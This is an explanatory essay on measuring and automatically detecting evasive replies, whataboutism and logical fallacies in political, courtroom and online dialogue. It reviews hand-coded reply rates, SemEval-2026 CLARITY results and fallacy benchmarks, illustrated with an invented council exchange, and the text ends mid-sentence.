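Psychologists counted unanswered questions by hand long before anyone wrote software to do it. The British psychologist Peter Bull measured the reply rate, the share of questions that get a direct answer. In televised interviews with Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock, who led Britain's two largest parties in the 1980s, Bull found a reply rate of 46 per cent. Harris studied other interviews with the same two politicians and found 39 per cent. These were the highest and lowest rates for politicians in Bull's 2003 review of five studies, in which other interviewees answered at least 70 per cent of questions. Diana, Princess of Wales, answered 78 per cent in her interview with Martin Bashir.

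Later politicians were no more direct. Party leaders directly answered an average of 38 per cent of questions during the British general elections of 2015 and 2017, and Theresa May directly answered 27 per cent across six broadcast interviews, according to the University of Salford's *Theresa May gives fewer direct answers than other recent Conservative prime ministers* (2019).

The Canadian psychologist Janet Bavelas looked for the cause of politicians' evasiveness in the questions they face rather than in their character. On her account, people equivocate (speak vaguely or tangentially) when they are in an "avoidance-avoidance conflict", where they have to respond but every direct answer would have bad consequences for them. The councillor in the Alder Street exchange may be in one. If the council counted the customers and most of them drive, a truthful answer would undermine the claim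 that the shops won't suffer. If nobody counted, a truthful answer would reveal that the claim had little evidence behind it. The councillor avoids both admissions by talking warmly about traders.

Bavelas, Black and colleagues report in *A Situational Explanation of Discourse* that ordinary people playing politicians in earlier experiments equivocated when every direct answer would have bad consequences. They then tested the idea at the Liberal Party of Canada's 1984 leadership convention, where they asked delegates whether the party could win the next election under John Turner, the leading candidate. Turner's supporters could simply say yes. For delegates who backed a rival, "yes" helped Turner and "no" disparaged the party. The design keeps the question and the occasion constant and varies only the consequences of a direct answer.

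*Equivocation and the rhetoric of modernization* (2000) tested the theory on five interviews that Tony Blair gave during the 1997 British election campaign. Blair tended to equivocate when a question about modernising the Labour Party created a conflict, and to reply when it did not. The association was very strong (phi, which measures how closely two yes-or-no variables go together, was 0.87 out of a possible 1). But this figure is only as reliable as the judgements about which questions created a conflict.

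If the theory is right, a politician's reply rate depends partly on the interviewer. May's 27 per cent could reflect her caution, hard questions, or both. Ranking politicians by reply rate would be unfair unless they had all faced similar questions.

### Three levels of clarity and nine types of reply

Bull's method needs a trained analyst for every interview. To automate it, researchers need categories that ordinary labellers can apply to thousands of replies. Some older typologies had more than thirty types, which would leave too few examples of each for software to learn from. In 2024, Thomas and colleagues reduced them to a two-layer taxonomy.

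The upper layer sorts replies into three levels of clarity. A clear reply allows only one interpretation, a clear non-reply openly withholds the information, and an ambivalent reply has the form of an answer but allows several interpretations. The lower layer divides these levels into nine types. The definitions below follow *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Sage and Greco, 2026), and the example replies are invented responses to the resident's question, "Has the council counted how many of the shops' customers come by car?"

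| Level | Type | What the reply does | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | States the information in the expected form | "Yes. We counted in May, and 31 per cent drive." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Gives the information indirectly | "We had two people outside the bakery all May, asking shoppers how they got there." |
| Ambivalent | General | Lacks the specifics requested | "We look at all sorts of evidence before we close a street." |
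| Ambivalent | Partial | Covers only part of the request | "We've done the bakery." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Starts on the topic, then makes a different point | "Customers matter, but what parents ask me about is speeding." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | "It's going to be a wonderful summer for this town." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Refuses to answer | "I won't discuss figures before the vote." |
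| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Says the speaker doesn't know | "I don't know whether anyone has counted." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | "Do you mean on weekdays or at weekends?" |

Thomas and colleagues call the lower layer the "evasion level", but several of its types aren't evasive. An implicit reply gives the resident the information. A clear non-reply doesn't, but the resident can see that. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) separates evasion from this kind of open refusal, which Grice calls opting out, because the hearer can usually see the reason for it. A tool that flagged everything except explicit replies would flag a councillor for honestly saying "I don't know". Dodging and deflection come closest to evasion. General and partial replies may be evasive, or they may give all the information the speaker has.

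The councillor's actual reply in turn 3, about caring for businesses and listening to traders, is hard to classify. It could be general, because listening to traders is vague evidence, or a deflection, because it shifts from counting to caring. A strict labeller might call it dodging because it contains nothing about a count. All three types belong to the ambivalent level, so people who disagree about the type could still agree about the level.

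### The interviews and the people who labelled them

Thomas and colleagues extracted 3,445 pairs of questions and answers from 287 interviews on the White House website, dating from 2006 to 2023 and covering four US presidents. Journalists often ask several things at once, so the researchers had ChatGPT split each compound question into single ones, and human labellers checked the results. Suppose the resident had asked, "Has anyone counted the customers, and when does the closure start?" The reply "In September" explicitly answers the second question but not the first. Without the split, labellers would have to call this reply partial, along with the replies to most other compound questions.

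The published files contain 3,448 training pairs and 308 test pairs, but many are duplicates. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026) removed the duplicates and had 2,061 pairs left. The duplicates probably occur because the parts of a compound question share the same original text and answer.

Three people without specialist training did most of the labelling, and an expert in political discourse checked it. Each training pair has one label. All three people labelled the test pairs, and their overall agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.64 for the three levels and 0.48 for the nine types. They almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (0.97), but they agreed less about whether a reply was clear or ambivalent (0.65). Among the nine types, their agreement was only 0.58 on whether a reply was general or explicit, and they also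 often disagreed about whether a reply was general or implicit.

Sage and Greco's raw counts for the 308 test pairs show how much the labellers disagreed. One labeller called 106 of the replies explicit, another 80 and the third 53, so the share of questions the presidents answered explicitly ranges from about a third to about a sixth. The labellers marked 29, 65 and 78 replies as general. A program trained on such labels can't match every labeller's judgments, however capable it is.

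### What the best systems achieved

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in language technology. In January 2026, entrants in its sixth task, CLARITY, had to predict the levels and types of 237 pairs whose labels they had not seen. The macro-F1 scores on the leaderboard were as follows.

| | Three levels | Nine types |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best entry (TeleAI) | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Second entry | 0.85 | 0.61 |
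| Middle entry | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Organisers' baseline, revised | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Number of ranked entries | 41 | 33 |

(Thomas and colleagues put the median for the nine types at about 0.52. That fits the nineteen teams they mention in their text but not the 33 entries on their leaderboard.)

The organisers ran a reference system, or baseline, for comparison. In the first version of their report, it scored 0.68 on both tasks, so the winner only equalled it on the nine types. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran Tan and Dinh Thien, 2026) gives the revised figures from the final version. TeleAI beats the revised baseline by 0.11 on the types, but only six entries beat that baseline on the levels.

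These are large gains over older models. In *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, got 56 per cent of the levels right and found only 27 per cent of the clear non-replies.

TeleAI's winning system for the nine types asks a language model for a series of narrower decisions:

1. The model sorts each reply into declining, claiming ignorance, asking for clarification, or "other", and gives a level of confidence.
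2. If it chose one of the three non-replies with low or medium confidence, another prompt reopens the decision with all nine types available. This prompt includes definitions, advice on the types that models tend to confuse with the first choice, and borderline examples.
3. Replies in the "other" group go to a prompt that chooses among the remaining six types.

Turn 3 should fall under "other", because the councillor doesn't refuse, claim ignorance or ask what the resident means. The last prompt then classifies it as general, deflection or dodging. TeleAI looked up the level from the predicted type's place in the taxonomy, so any of those three types would give "ambivalent".

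Predicting the type first can help partly because of that lookup, since many mistakes between neighbouring types don't affect the higher-level label. The types also give the model more concrete things to check. "Does the reply change the subject after the first sentence?" is easier to apply than "Does this reply allow more than one interpretation?" Thomas and colleagues found that systems which used the hierarchy of labels did best, but those systems also differed from the rest in other ways. Sage and Greco made a cleaner comparison with RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model that learns the task from labelled examples. The large version scored about the same whether they trained it on the levels directly (0.658) or on the types first (0.661). The benefit may be limited to models that can follow written definitions.

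#### Generous marking

For the nine types, SemEval's *CLARITY* page states that a prediction counted as correct if it matched any of the three labellers. If one labeller had called turn 3 general, another a deflection and the third a dodge, any of those predictions would have been counted as correct. This is a sensible way to treat honest disagreement, but it means the score of 0.68 doesn't measure agreement with a single careful reader.

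Sage and Greco scored their systems against each of the three labellers separately. On the public test pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored between 0.34 and 0.37, and its answer matched at least one labeller's for 48 per cent of the pairs. The same system scored 0.50 in the competition, probably because the hidden pairs were easier. The marking can't explain all of that rise, because the system's score on the levels also rose, from 0.63 to 0.74, and each pair has only one correct level.

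#### Which types the software misses

Results differ widely across the nine types, which an average doesn't show. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien, whose team came eighth at classifying the types, report their best system's results for each type on the 308 public test pairs. The system used xAI's Grok-4-Fast, instructed to reason about directness and topic before choosing a label.

| Type | Precision | Recall |
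|---|---:|---:|
| Explicit | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Implicit | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| General | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Partial | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Deflection | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Dodging | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Declining | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Claims ignorance | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Clarification | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The system is good at recognising open refusals, but listeners can easily recognise these themselves. Its perfect score for clarification is based on about four examples. When it labels a reply as dodging, it is usually right, but it misses four in five dodges. It finds about half of the deflections, but nearly four in five of its deflection labels are wrong.

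Many of the errors come from reading too much into vague language. Of the dodges it misclassified, the system labelled 26 per cent as implicit answers, as if the speaker had hinted at the information. It also labelled 42 per cent of implicit replies as explicit, and Tran Tan and Dinh Thien suspect that it counts a reply as direct if it stays on topic. Turn 3 could easily get past such a system. As a possible remedy, they propose a second check on whether the answer contains the requested information, but they did not test it.

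The levels are more reliable, but a system that scores well on them can still wrongly flag many clear replies. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a system that scored 0.85 on the levels, the same as the second-placed entry. On the public test pairs, its final version marked 68 per cent of the clear replies as clear and the other 32 per cent as ambivalent or as non-replies. If every reply not marked as clear were flagged, about 89 per cent of the flags on those pairs would still be correct, because three quarters of the presidents' replies really were unclear.

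If a smaller share of replies were unclear, the same error rates would make a larger share of the system's flags wrong. Suppose people in a local consultation gave clear replies to 800 of 1,000 questions. The system would correctly flag about 182 of the 200 unclear replies and wrongly flag about 253 of the clear ones, so 58 per cent of its flags would be wrong. The error rates also vary between samples. On the hidden pairs, even the system's first stage misjudged only 12 per cent of clear replies.

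Newer models will probably improve on these January results, but they can't remove the labellers' disagreement. Better transcripts and definitions might reduce it.

### Parliaments, hearings, courts and companies

A detector built on presidential interviews has learned from only four presidents, all answering questions in English. Thomas and colleagues warn that it may not transfer to parliamentary debates, press briefings or other political systems, and studies of other settings support this warning.

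At Prime Minister's Questions, the weekly session in which British MPs question the head of government, direct answers are rarer than in interviews. Bull and Strawson, in *Can't answer?*, coded 23 sessions from Theresa May's first term by hand and found that May replied to 11 per cent of the questions from Jeremy Corbyn, the opposition leader. She rarely refused openly. She usually ignored the question, modified it, or stated or implied that an earlier answer had dealt with it. A detector can judge "I have already answered that" only by finding the earlier reply and checking it. Flags would also be less informative here, since a program that flagged every reply would be right 89 per cent of the time.

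Software for parliaments and hearings has begun to appear. Thomas and colleagues cite Alvarez and Morrier's use of language models to measure the quality of answers in political question sessions, and CoCoHD, a dataset of US congressional committee hearings. In a hearing, a committee member usually has only a few minutes, so a witness can use them up with a long reply that stays on topic but never answers the question. Labeling each answer would not show that the member had no time left for other questions.

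A lawyer cross-examining a witness has more power to insist on an answer. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) collects 3,325 question-answer pairs from three well-known US criminal trials. In one, a prosecutor asked Richard Ofshe, an expert witness on police coercion, how many states and how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. Ofshe answered that no state ever had. The prosecutor asked again, "How many courts?", and Ofshe described a case in which a court had rejected a line of testimony that depended on his. Software that split the compound question in two, as the prosecutor did, would find that the first reply left out courts.

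Zheng and colleagues asked models how much each reply helped or harmed the witness's side, rather than whether it answered the question, and compared the models' judgements with people's. Larger models came closer to the human judgements, but models with extra reasoning often did worse, especially at recognising harm. In one exchange, a flight attendant accused of falsifying an incident report replied that a colleague had once corrected one. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, identified the deflection and judged that the reply hurt the witness, although it helped the witness escape the charge, at least for the moment. In Tran Tan and Dinh Thien's experiments on presidential interviews, by contrast, reasoning raised the scores of both model families they tried. The tasks differ, though, because deciding whether an answer contains some information requires comparing two texts, while deciding who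 benefits from it also requires a view of each side's goals.

Company executives face similar questioning on earnings calls, where financial analysts ask about quarterly results. Nuaimi and colleagues released a dataset of these exchanges in 2025, with replies labelled as direct, intermediate or fully evasive. The labels correspond closely to the three clarity levels and draw on the same theories of equivocation. Even so, when Sage and Greco trained RoBERTa on the earnings calls before training it on the presidents' answers, its scores consistently fell. They did not find out whether the cause was the difference between executives and presidents or their own training settings. The result is still a reason for caution about using a political detector on executives, or the reverse.

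### Why an unclear answer does not show intent to deceive

Thomas and colleagues chose to label what a reply does, not why the speaker gave it. They caution against using a system's output on its own as evidence about a politician, and they describe the labels as structured human judgements, not authoritative findings about honesty, intent or character.

Speakers can be unclear for many reasons besides deceit. They may lose track of a compound question or feel embarrassed to admit that they don't know the answer. Bavelas's conflicts also arise for people with nothing shameful to hide. A delegate who doubts that Turner can win may be vague out of loyalty to the party, and a minister may be vague because either answer would upset a negotiation.

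Some apparent evasions come from the software or its data. A bad split can pair a reply with a question slightly different from the one asked. A transcript leaves out tone, hesitation and gesture, so it omits a nod and makes a sarcastic "Oh, certainly" look like a yes. Missing background knowledge has the same effect. When Thomas and colleagues introduced their dataset, they gave the example of a person who is asked whether the Federal Reserve made the right move and answers that Bernanke is doing a great job. A model lacking the information that Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve would label this answer an evasion.

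A deceitful answer can also be clear. If the councillor invented the figure and said, "Yes, 31 per cent drive," the reply would be explicit and would get the best label in the taxonomy. An honest councillor who said, "I think somebody looked at that, but I'd have to check," would get a worse one. Using these clarity labels to rank speakers by honesty would therefore favour confident liars.

Turn 3 is still not a good answer, because the resident doesn't know whether anyone counted the customers. A detector can report that much from the transcript, but whether the councillor was hiding something depends on facts outside it. If the council's files contained a finished count that the councillor had read that morning, the resident would have good evidence of concealment. If the councillor had never heard of any count, the same reply would be mere waffle.

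## Detecting a change of subject

In turn 5, the councillor responds to the resident's question with another question, "What about your residents' association?" People often have good reasons to ask a new question before they answer an old one, so a detector can't treat every new question as a change of subject. It needs a way to distinguish which questions help answer the earlier one.

Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, a linguistics paper that first circulated in 1996, describes conversation as a game in which people try to find out together how things are. Questions set up a choice between possible answers, and assertions choose among them. Once the participants accept a question, they are committed to it until they answer it or find that they can't. Newer questions sit on top of older ones in a stack, and the top one is the question under discussion. After turn 2,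 the Alder Street stack might look like this, from bottom to top:

1. Will the closure hurt the shops?
2. How many of the shops' customers come by car?
3. Has the council counted them?

Roberts then defines relevance. An assertion is relevant if it gives at least a partial answer to the top question, which means that it settles whether at least one of the possible answers is true. A question is relevant if it is part of a strategy for answering the top question. The councillor could have done any of four things with turn 2:

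- Answer it: "Yes, we counted in May."
- Narrow it: "Do you mean the shops at the school end?"
- Challenge its premise: "Drivers won't be lost customers. The car park behind the shops stays open."
- Replace it: "What about your summer fair?"

The third reply doesn't mention the count, but it isn't evasive, because it bears on whether the shops will suffer. According to Roberts, an answer to a question lower in the stack releases people from the ones above it. In one of the paper's examples, people can stop asking whether John is allergic to clams once they learn that he keeps kosher, because they only wanted to know about the allergy to help answer a larger question. The fourth reply can't be defended this way, because whether the residents' association once counted customers has no bearing on any of the three questions.

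Writers of debate essays often replace a question with a better one. *Argument Collapse* (2026), a study of long-form public debate, labels paragraphs "reframing" when they reject a misleading framing, narrow the issue or substitute a better way of seeing the question. It treats reframing as an ordinary argumentative move, alongside support and rebuttal.

Roberts's account fits cooperative talk best. People can refuse a question, and in an argument they may disagree about what it is. The account also has trouble with remarks about the discussion itself, according to the thesis *Discourse-level information structure and the challenge of metadiscursives*. The resident's "That's not an answer" in turn 4 doesn't address whether anyone counted the customers, so a detector that applied the definition literally might flag the resident for complaining about the evasion.

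### Why the wording doesn't settle it

The simplest detector of a changed subject would measure how many words a reply shares with the question. It would wrongly flag "Thirty-one per cent", which answers the resident's question without repeating any of its words. It could also miss "The council values the shops' customers, however they come", which doesn't answer the question but repeats "council", "shops", "customers" and "come".

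Looking for the phrase "what about" works no better. Suppose the resident had said, "Nobody has ever closed this street on a shopping day, so we can't know what it does to trade." If the councillor replied, "What about your summer fair?", that would be relevant, because the fair closed the street on a Saturday and the shops' takings from that day are evidence. The same reply to "Has the council counted the customers?" is a deflection. Both exchanges are about the same street and shops, so checking the topic wouldn't distinguish them either.

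*Paying Attention to Deflections* (Phi, Salek Faramarzi and colleagues, 2024) draws on linguists' work to show that the phrase "what about" can suggest a solution, challenge a statement, add detail to the discussion or redirect it. Whataboutism can also occur without the phrase. When Ukraine's president promised on Twitter to hold Russian invaders to account for war crimes, someone replied, "Coming from a govt that congratulated Bola Tinubu of Nigeria. Funny people".

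### The first datasets devoted to whataboutism

Before 2024, researchers trained software to detect whataboutism mainly on collections of propaganda. One widely used set of news articles had 76 examples, all labeled as propaganda. Phi and colleagues built two larger datasets from arguments between ordinary users on divisive topics.

| | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comments or replies | 1,642 | 1,202 |
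| Labelled as whataboutism | 202 | 508 |
| Agreement between labellers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Three people labelled each item after watching the whole video or reading the whole Twitter conversation. Their agreement was good for this kind of task and better on Twitter, where each reply responds to a known tweet. A YouTube comment may respond to the video, an earlier comment or nothing in particular.

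Phi and colleagues found that whataboutism, redirection and tu quoque overlap only partly. They show this with eight examples, two of which count as all three. A comment under a video about Russians fleeing Putin's war says that Fox News, Republicans and Trump "all defended this monster". This comment redirects the topic, but the labellers didn't call it whataboutism. Another comment, under a video about American outrage over Russian bounties, says that the US military did the same to indigenous people. It counts only as tu quoque. Because the examples were hand-picked, they don't show how often the categories differ.

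One of the eight also casts doubt on the labels. A video reports an expert's view that Russia is not winning in Ukraine, and a commenter replies that bombing buildings four miles from the centre of Kyiv "doesn't sound like losing", then asks how close the Ukrainians have got to Moscow. The labellers called this comment whataboutism without redirection. By Roberts's definition the comment is relevant, because it offers evidence (good or bad) on whether Russia is winning. A detector trained on such labels would flag some replies that address the question.

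### Picking a contrast by attention

Phi and colleagues reasoned that a detector should judge a comment against the discussion around it. Their method works as follows:

1. Take the comment to be classified. Pick at random one comment that people have labelled as whataboutism and one that they haven't, both from the same video or Twitter thread.
2. Turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
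3. Feed the three embeddings together into a small neural network. The network computes attention weights, which set how much each comment influences the processing of the others.
4. Read off the weights from the network's last layer and select the comment with the highest one. The method treats this as the most useful contrast.
5. Join the selected comment to the original and pass the pair to a classifier, which gives the verdict.

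The usual way to pick a contrast is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. It measures how similar two comments are in general meaning, so the two uses of "What about your summer fair?" would come out as identical. Attention weights come from a network trained on the whataboutism labels, so they can reflect differences in how the comments are used.

The F1 scores below are for the whataboutism category alone. The first row shows the score a program would get by flagging everything as whataboutism, which depends only on the share of whataboutism in each dataset.

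| | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flag everything | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Best simple baseline | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Contrast picked by attention, best run | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Contrast picked by attention, average of 50 runs | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Contrast picked by cosine similarity, average | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Contrast picked at random, average | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The baselines are standard language models (BERT on YouTube, RoBERTa on Twitter) trained on the labels without a contrasting comment. The new method clearly beats them only in its best run. On average, it does slightly better on YouTube and no better on Twitter. Cosine similarity does no better than random selection, which supports the claim that similar meaning is the wrong thing to measure. However, attention improves on random selection by only 0.02 and 0.04.

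The test sets are also small. The YouTube set has about 30 whataboutisms. The best run finds 53 per cent of them and BERT finds 36 per cent, a difference of about five comments, though BERT's flags are more often correct (72 per cent against 63). Step 1 is also a practical problem, because it needs labelled comments from the same thread and a new argument has none.

Phi and colleagues found that adding the video's transcript made every model worse, a side result that may matter more than their method. They had expected the transcript to help, since it contains what the commenters are responding to, but other people's comments were a better guide. Under a popular video, the question under discussion seems to be whatever the commenters are arguing about, which may not be the video's subject.

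### How newer language models do

Phi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, large language models that are now several generations old. The models scored at most 0.65 on Twitter, below the simple baselines. GPT-3.5 did well on textbook whataboutism but struggled when people phrased it differently.

More recent results come from related tasks and are still poor. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, labelled 222 documents, consisting of Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts. They asked five language models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each sentence contained "distraction", a category that covers whataboutism, red herrings, straw men and appeals to pity. With instructions but no training on the corpus, the models had F1 scores of 0.08 to 0.28 for distraction,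 compared with 0.33 to 0.50 for manipulative wording. Smaller models trained on the corpus scored 0.17 on whataboutism in Bulgarian and zero in Polish and Russian, but the three test sets had only 16 examples of whataboutism between them.

None of the five models was among the strongest of 2026, and a stronger one would probably do better. But a better model won't fix the problem with the unit of analysis, because a single sentence seldom contains the information needed to detect a change of subject. Piskorski and colleagues report that their human labellers found whataboutism and red herrings especially hard to spot in complex debates, because switching topic there "feels relevant". The labellers had to consider the broad context and notice when the focus had shifted without justification.

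*When Agents Persuade* (2026) shows how much easier detection is when the evidence lies within a single sentence. Its detector reached a macro-F1 of 0.82 on six propaganda techniques. The paper leaves whataboutism to future work, and it excludes repetition because a sentence-by-sentence detector can't detect it.

People can already use tools of this kind. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes software that highlights sentences containing any of 23 persuasion techniques, which fall into six groups, including distraction. Hovering over a sentence shows the technique's name. The classifier's macro-F1 averages about 0.24 across nine languages, so for many techniques readers should treat a highlight as a reason to check the sentence themselves.

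### Whether whataboutism is a foul

The case against whataboutism is that it doesn't answer the original criticism. In a 1974 letter to the *Irish Times*, Sean O'Conaill complained about "the Whatabouts", who met every condemnation of the Provisional IRA with a list of wrongs by its enemies. Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, accepts that those wrongs were relevant to the wider conflict, but citing them drew attention away from the IRA violence being criticised.

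In Bowell's example, a father tells Billy to tidy his room before football practice, and Billy objects that his brother Bobby's room is just as bad and Bobby has been allowed out. Billy may be right that this is unfair, but it doesn't follow that he needn't tidy his room. Casey and Aikin (2024), in *What About Whataboutism?*, add that nobody could rank wrongs against each other without first looking at each one on its own, which is what the critic was trying to do. The availability of this defence may also weaken norms of civility, as it does in a mathematical model by Eliaz and Spiegler (2026) in *Whataboutism*.

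The defence is that people can ask "what about" to demand one standard for everyone, and that some unfairness only shows up in a comparison. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that someone who says "I hate cats" isn't biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. Bowell describes an employee, Taylor, whose manager asks them to give up a weekend for an urgent project but spares a colleague, Rowan, who has a hockey final. "What about Rowan?" is a good reply because the unfairness is a reason to refuse. People can also use the move to argue for doing more. Jay Marlowe asked why New Zealand had welcomed Ukrainians when it had done less for others fleeing violence, and concluded that it should take in more refugees.

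Casey and Aikin argue that it is legitimate to ask about an alternative that has been left out, because a reason for doing something is a reason for doing it rather than something else. If Tamir wants a dishwasher, Ronda can reasonably ask about the cost and the heat in the kitchen. But she can also go on to ask about the noise, the water, the electricity and the residue on the glasses until the proposal fails because of the number of questions, however minor each one is.

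Both sides are right, but about different disputes. Somebody else's similar act rarely helps to settle whether an act was wrong, but the comparison is the whole argument when the question is whether it is fair to single someone out. Many real criticisms raise both questions, which probably helps explain why participants in the Amsterdam experiments rated "you too" replies as slightly reasonable. Even a fair challenge leaves the first question to be answered. A councillor who said, "No, we didn't count, and I notice you didn't either" would have dealt with both.

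### What a detector would have to check

To tell a fair challenge from a deflection, a detector would first need to identify the question under discussion, even when nobody has stated it. It would then have to work out what conclusion the speaker is drawing from the comparison, which the speaker often leaves unsaid. "You didn't count either" could support "so I don't have to answer", "so counting isn't normal practice" or "so let's both count next time".

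The assistant would also need to know whether the two cases are alike. Under Bowell's test, the excluded case must be sufficiently similar to the one under discussion, or better or worse in a way that matters. Small facts can reverse the result. Billy has no complaint if Bobby has promised to tidy up when he gets home, and Taylor has none if Rowan gave up a match to work the previous weekend. Turn 5 does badly on this test, but it would do much better if the association had campaigned, without asking for a count, to close the next street permanently.

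A charge of double standards also needs evidence from more than one occasion. Phan and colleagues test language models for political bias by giving them the same request about matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, because each answer may be defensible alone and the slant appears only when the answers are compared. A detector could likewise compare a speaker's comments on similar cases, if the speaker had made any. But the models that would make the comparison are inconsistent themselves. On the study's measure of even-handed framing, GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent and the best of the leading models scored 47 per cent.

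Finally, the detector should also read the turns that follow a possible change of subject. The blog post *When is a whataboutism not fallacious?* (2015) describes someone who wants to help John and Mary and meets the objection that this leaves out Ezekiel. One proper response is to admit the unfairness and argue that helping John and Mary matters more. The resident's reply in turn 6, that the fair was one Saturday and the closure is permanent, is proper in the same way. The councillor could then dispute that difference or return to the count, but does neither in turn 7.

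## Detecting fallacies

When the councillor says "Until you can prove it, I see no reason to doubt what I said", a program could decide whether the line contains a fallacy, name the fallacy, mark the words where it occurs, or write out the unstated premise. The premise here is something like "a claim that nobody has disproved is true". Researchers usually call the yes-or-no decision "detection" and the naming "classification".

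The unstated premise would give the councillor the most to argue with, but it is hard to extract. *Flee the Flaw* (Robbani, Reisert and colleagues, 2024) provides templates for extracting it. In one example, a student advises against advanced courses at Stanford because a course on language processing hurt the student's grades. The template separates the stated reason (advanced courses lower grades) from its hidden support (one advanced course lowered one student's grades), which shows that the argument generalises from a single case. Two annotators agreed moderately on which template fitted each of 400 arguments (0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). Language models of the time chose the right template in only 47 per cent of cases, even though the prompt named the fallacy.

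### How researchers collected fallacies

Early datasets were narrow. In 2018, Habernal and colleagues collected personal attacks from ChangeMyView. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) reports that Habernal's labellers agreed well on what was a personal attack (a kappa of 0.79) but poorly on subtypes such as tu quoque. Goffredo and colleagues then labelled six types of fallacy in US presidential debates, with moderate agreement between labellers.

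Helwe and colleagues kept disagreements over labels, which most projects had settled by discussing or voting until one label remained. They relabelled 200 texts from earlier datasets and allowed several correct answers for the same passage. One example is the argument that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because they won the last one. This could be a false cause, if the two results are unrelated, or an oversimplified one, if the earlier win helps but other things matter too. A system gets full credit for either answer. "No fallacy" can also be an acceptable answer, in which case a system isn't penalised for leaving the passage unflagged. About three in ten of the labelled passages had more than one acceptable fallacy.

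Even with this leniency, the task is hard for people. Four volunteers who labelled 20 of the texts had an average F1 score of 0.75 for finding fallacious passages, but only 0.19 when they also had to choose the type from a list of more than twenty. GPT-3.5 scored 0.63 and 0.14 on the full set.

Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024), in *CoCoLoFa*, avoided the search for fallacies by ordering them. They showed 143 crowd workers a news article and asked each to write a comment that either committed an assigned fallacy or committed none, with suggestions from GPT-4. This produced 7,706 comments covering eight types. When two linguists checked 237 of the comments, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.47, and they disagreed more about whether a comment was fallacious than about which fallacy it was. For example, one comment held that the majority's voice should guide lawmakers because that is what democracy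 is about. One linguist marked it as a fallacious appeal to authority, and the other thought it was a fair point about what democracy means. (Judgements can also shift with the name attached to a comment, an effect that *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found to be stronger in people than in language models.)

### How recent models score

*Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) tested six language models on LOGIC, a collection of short examples of 13 types of fallacy, taken from educational quizzes. Given only the names of the types, OpenAI's o4-mini chose the right one for 62 per cent of the examples. It reached 74 per cent when the prompt also contained similar examples, explanations of them and a list of typical patterns, such as "You asked about X, but I will tell you about Y" for a red herring. The best results of the other five models ranged from 68 to 74 per cent.

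Scores vary widely between datasets. In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) applied one prompting method to five datasets. GPT-4's macro-F1 ranged from 0.20 on propaganda in news articles to 0.83 on short dialogues from an educational game. A high score can also reflect an uneven mix of fallacy types in the test set. Papadopulos and colleagues report 82 per cent accuracy for o4-mini on presidential debates, but 62.5 per cent of the test items are of one type, emotional language.

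Newer models would probably score higher on all of these. However, a better score on LOGIC would not show that a detector is safe to use. LOGIC contains only fallacies, so a detector could name every one correctly and still label every sound argument as fallacious.

Tests that include text without fallacies show that false alarms are a real danger. Yeh and colleagues had one of their linguists label 500 comments by *New York Times* readers. GPT-4o found 84 per cent of the comments that contained one of the eight fallacies tested, but only 21 per cent of its flags were correct. If fallacies outside the eight also count, that figure rises to 52 per cent.

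Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, found the same tendency in nine models, including Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They mixed 502 posts from a Reddit forum for joke science questions ("Why do meteors always land in craters?") with 502 ordinary sentences from the web. The models missed almost none of the fallacies, perhaps because the jokes are blatant, but wrongly flagged many of the ordinary sentences. For example, Claude 3.7 flagged the advice that a beginner should start with a flat board as too general. Models that reason at length before they answer tended to raise more false alarms, although they were better at naming the fallacies. Xu and colleagues suspect that giving a model a task about fallacies biases it toward finding one.

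### Valid arguments that look like fallacies

A low false-positive rate on a benchmark can also mislead, because it depends on which non-fallacious arguments the benchmark contains. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) examine this problem in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, using Walton's argument schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions that a sound use of it can answer. For an appeal to expert opinion, one question is whether the person cited is an expert in the relevant field. An argument about the climate that cites a climatologist passes this test, but one that cites a talk-show host fails. The two arguments have the same form, so a detector can separate them only by checking the answer to the question.

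Benchmarks rarely require a program to distinguish fallacies from valid arguments that use the same scheme. Two annotators coded 183 items from the non-fallacious classes of four benchmarks and found only three valid arguments that shared a scheme with one of the fallacies. The rest used other patterns of reasoning or were not arguments at all. A program could therefore learn to label every appeal to an expert as a fallacy and rarely be marked wrong.

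Singh and colleagues therefore built the missing arguments:

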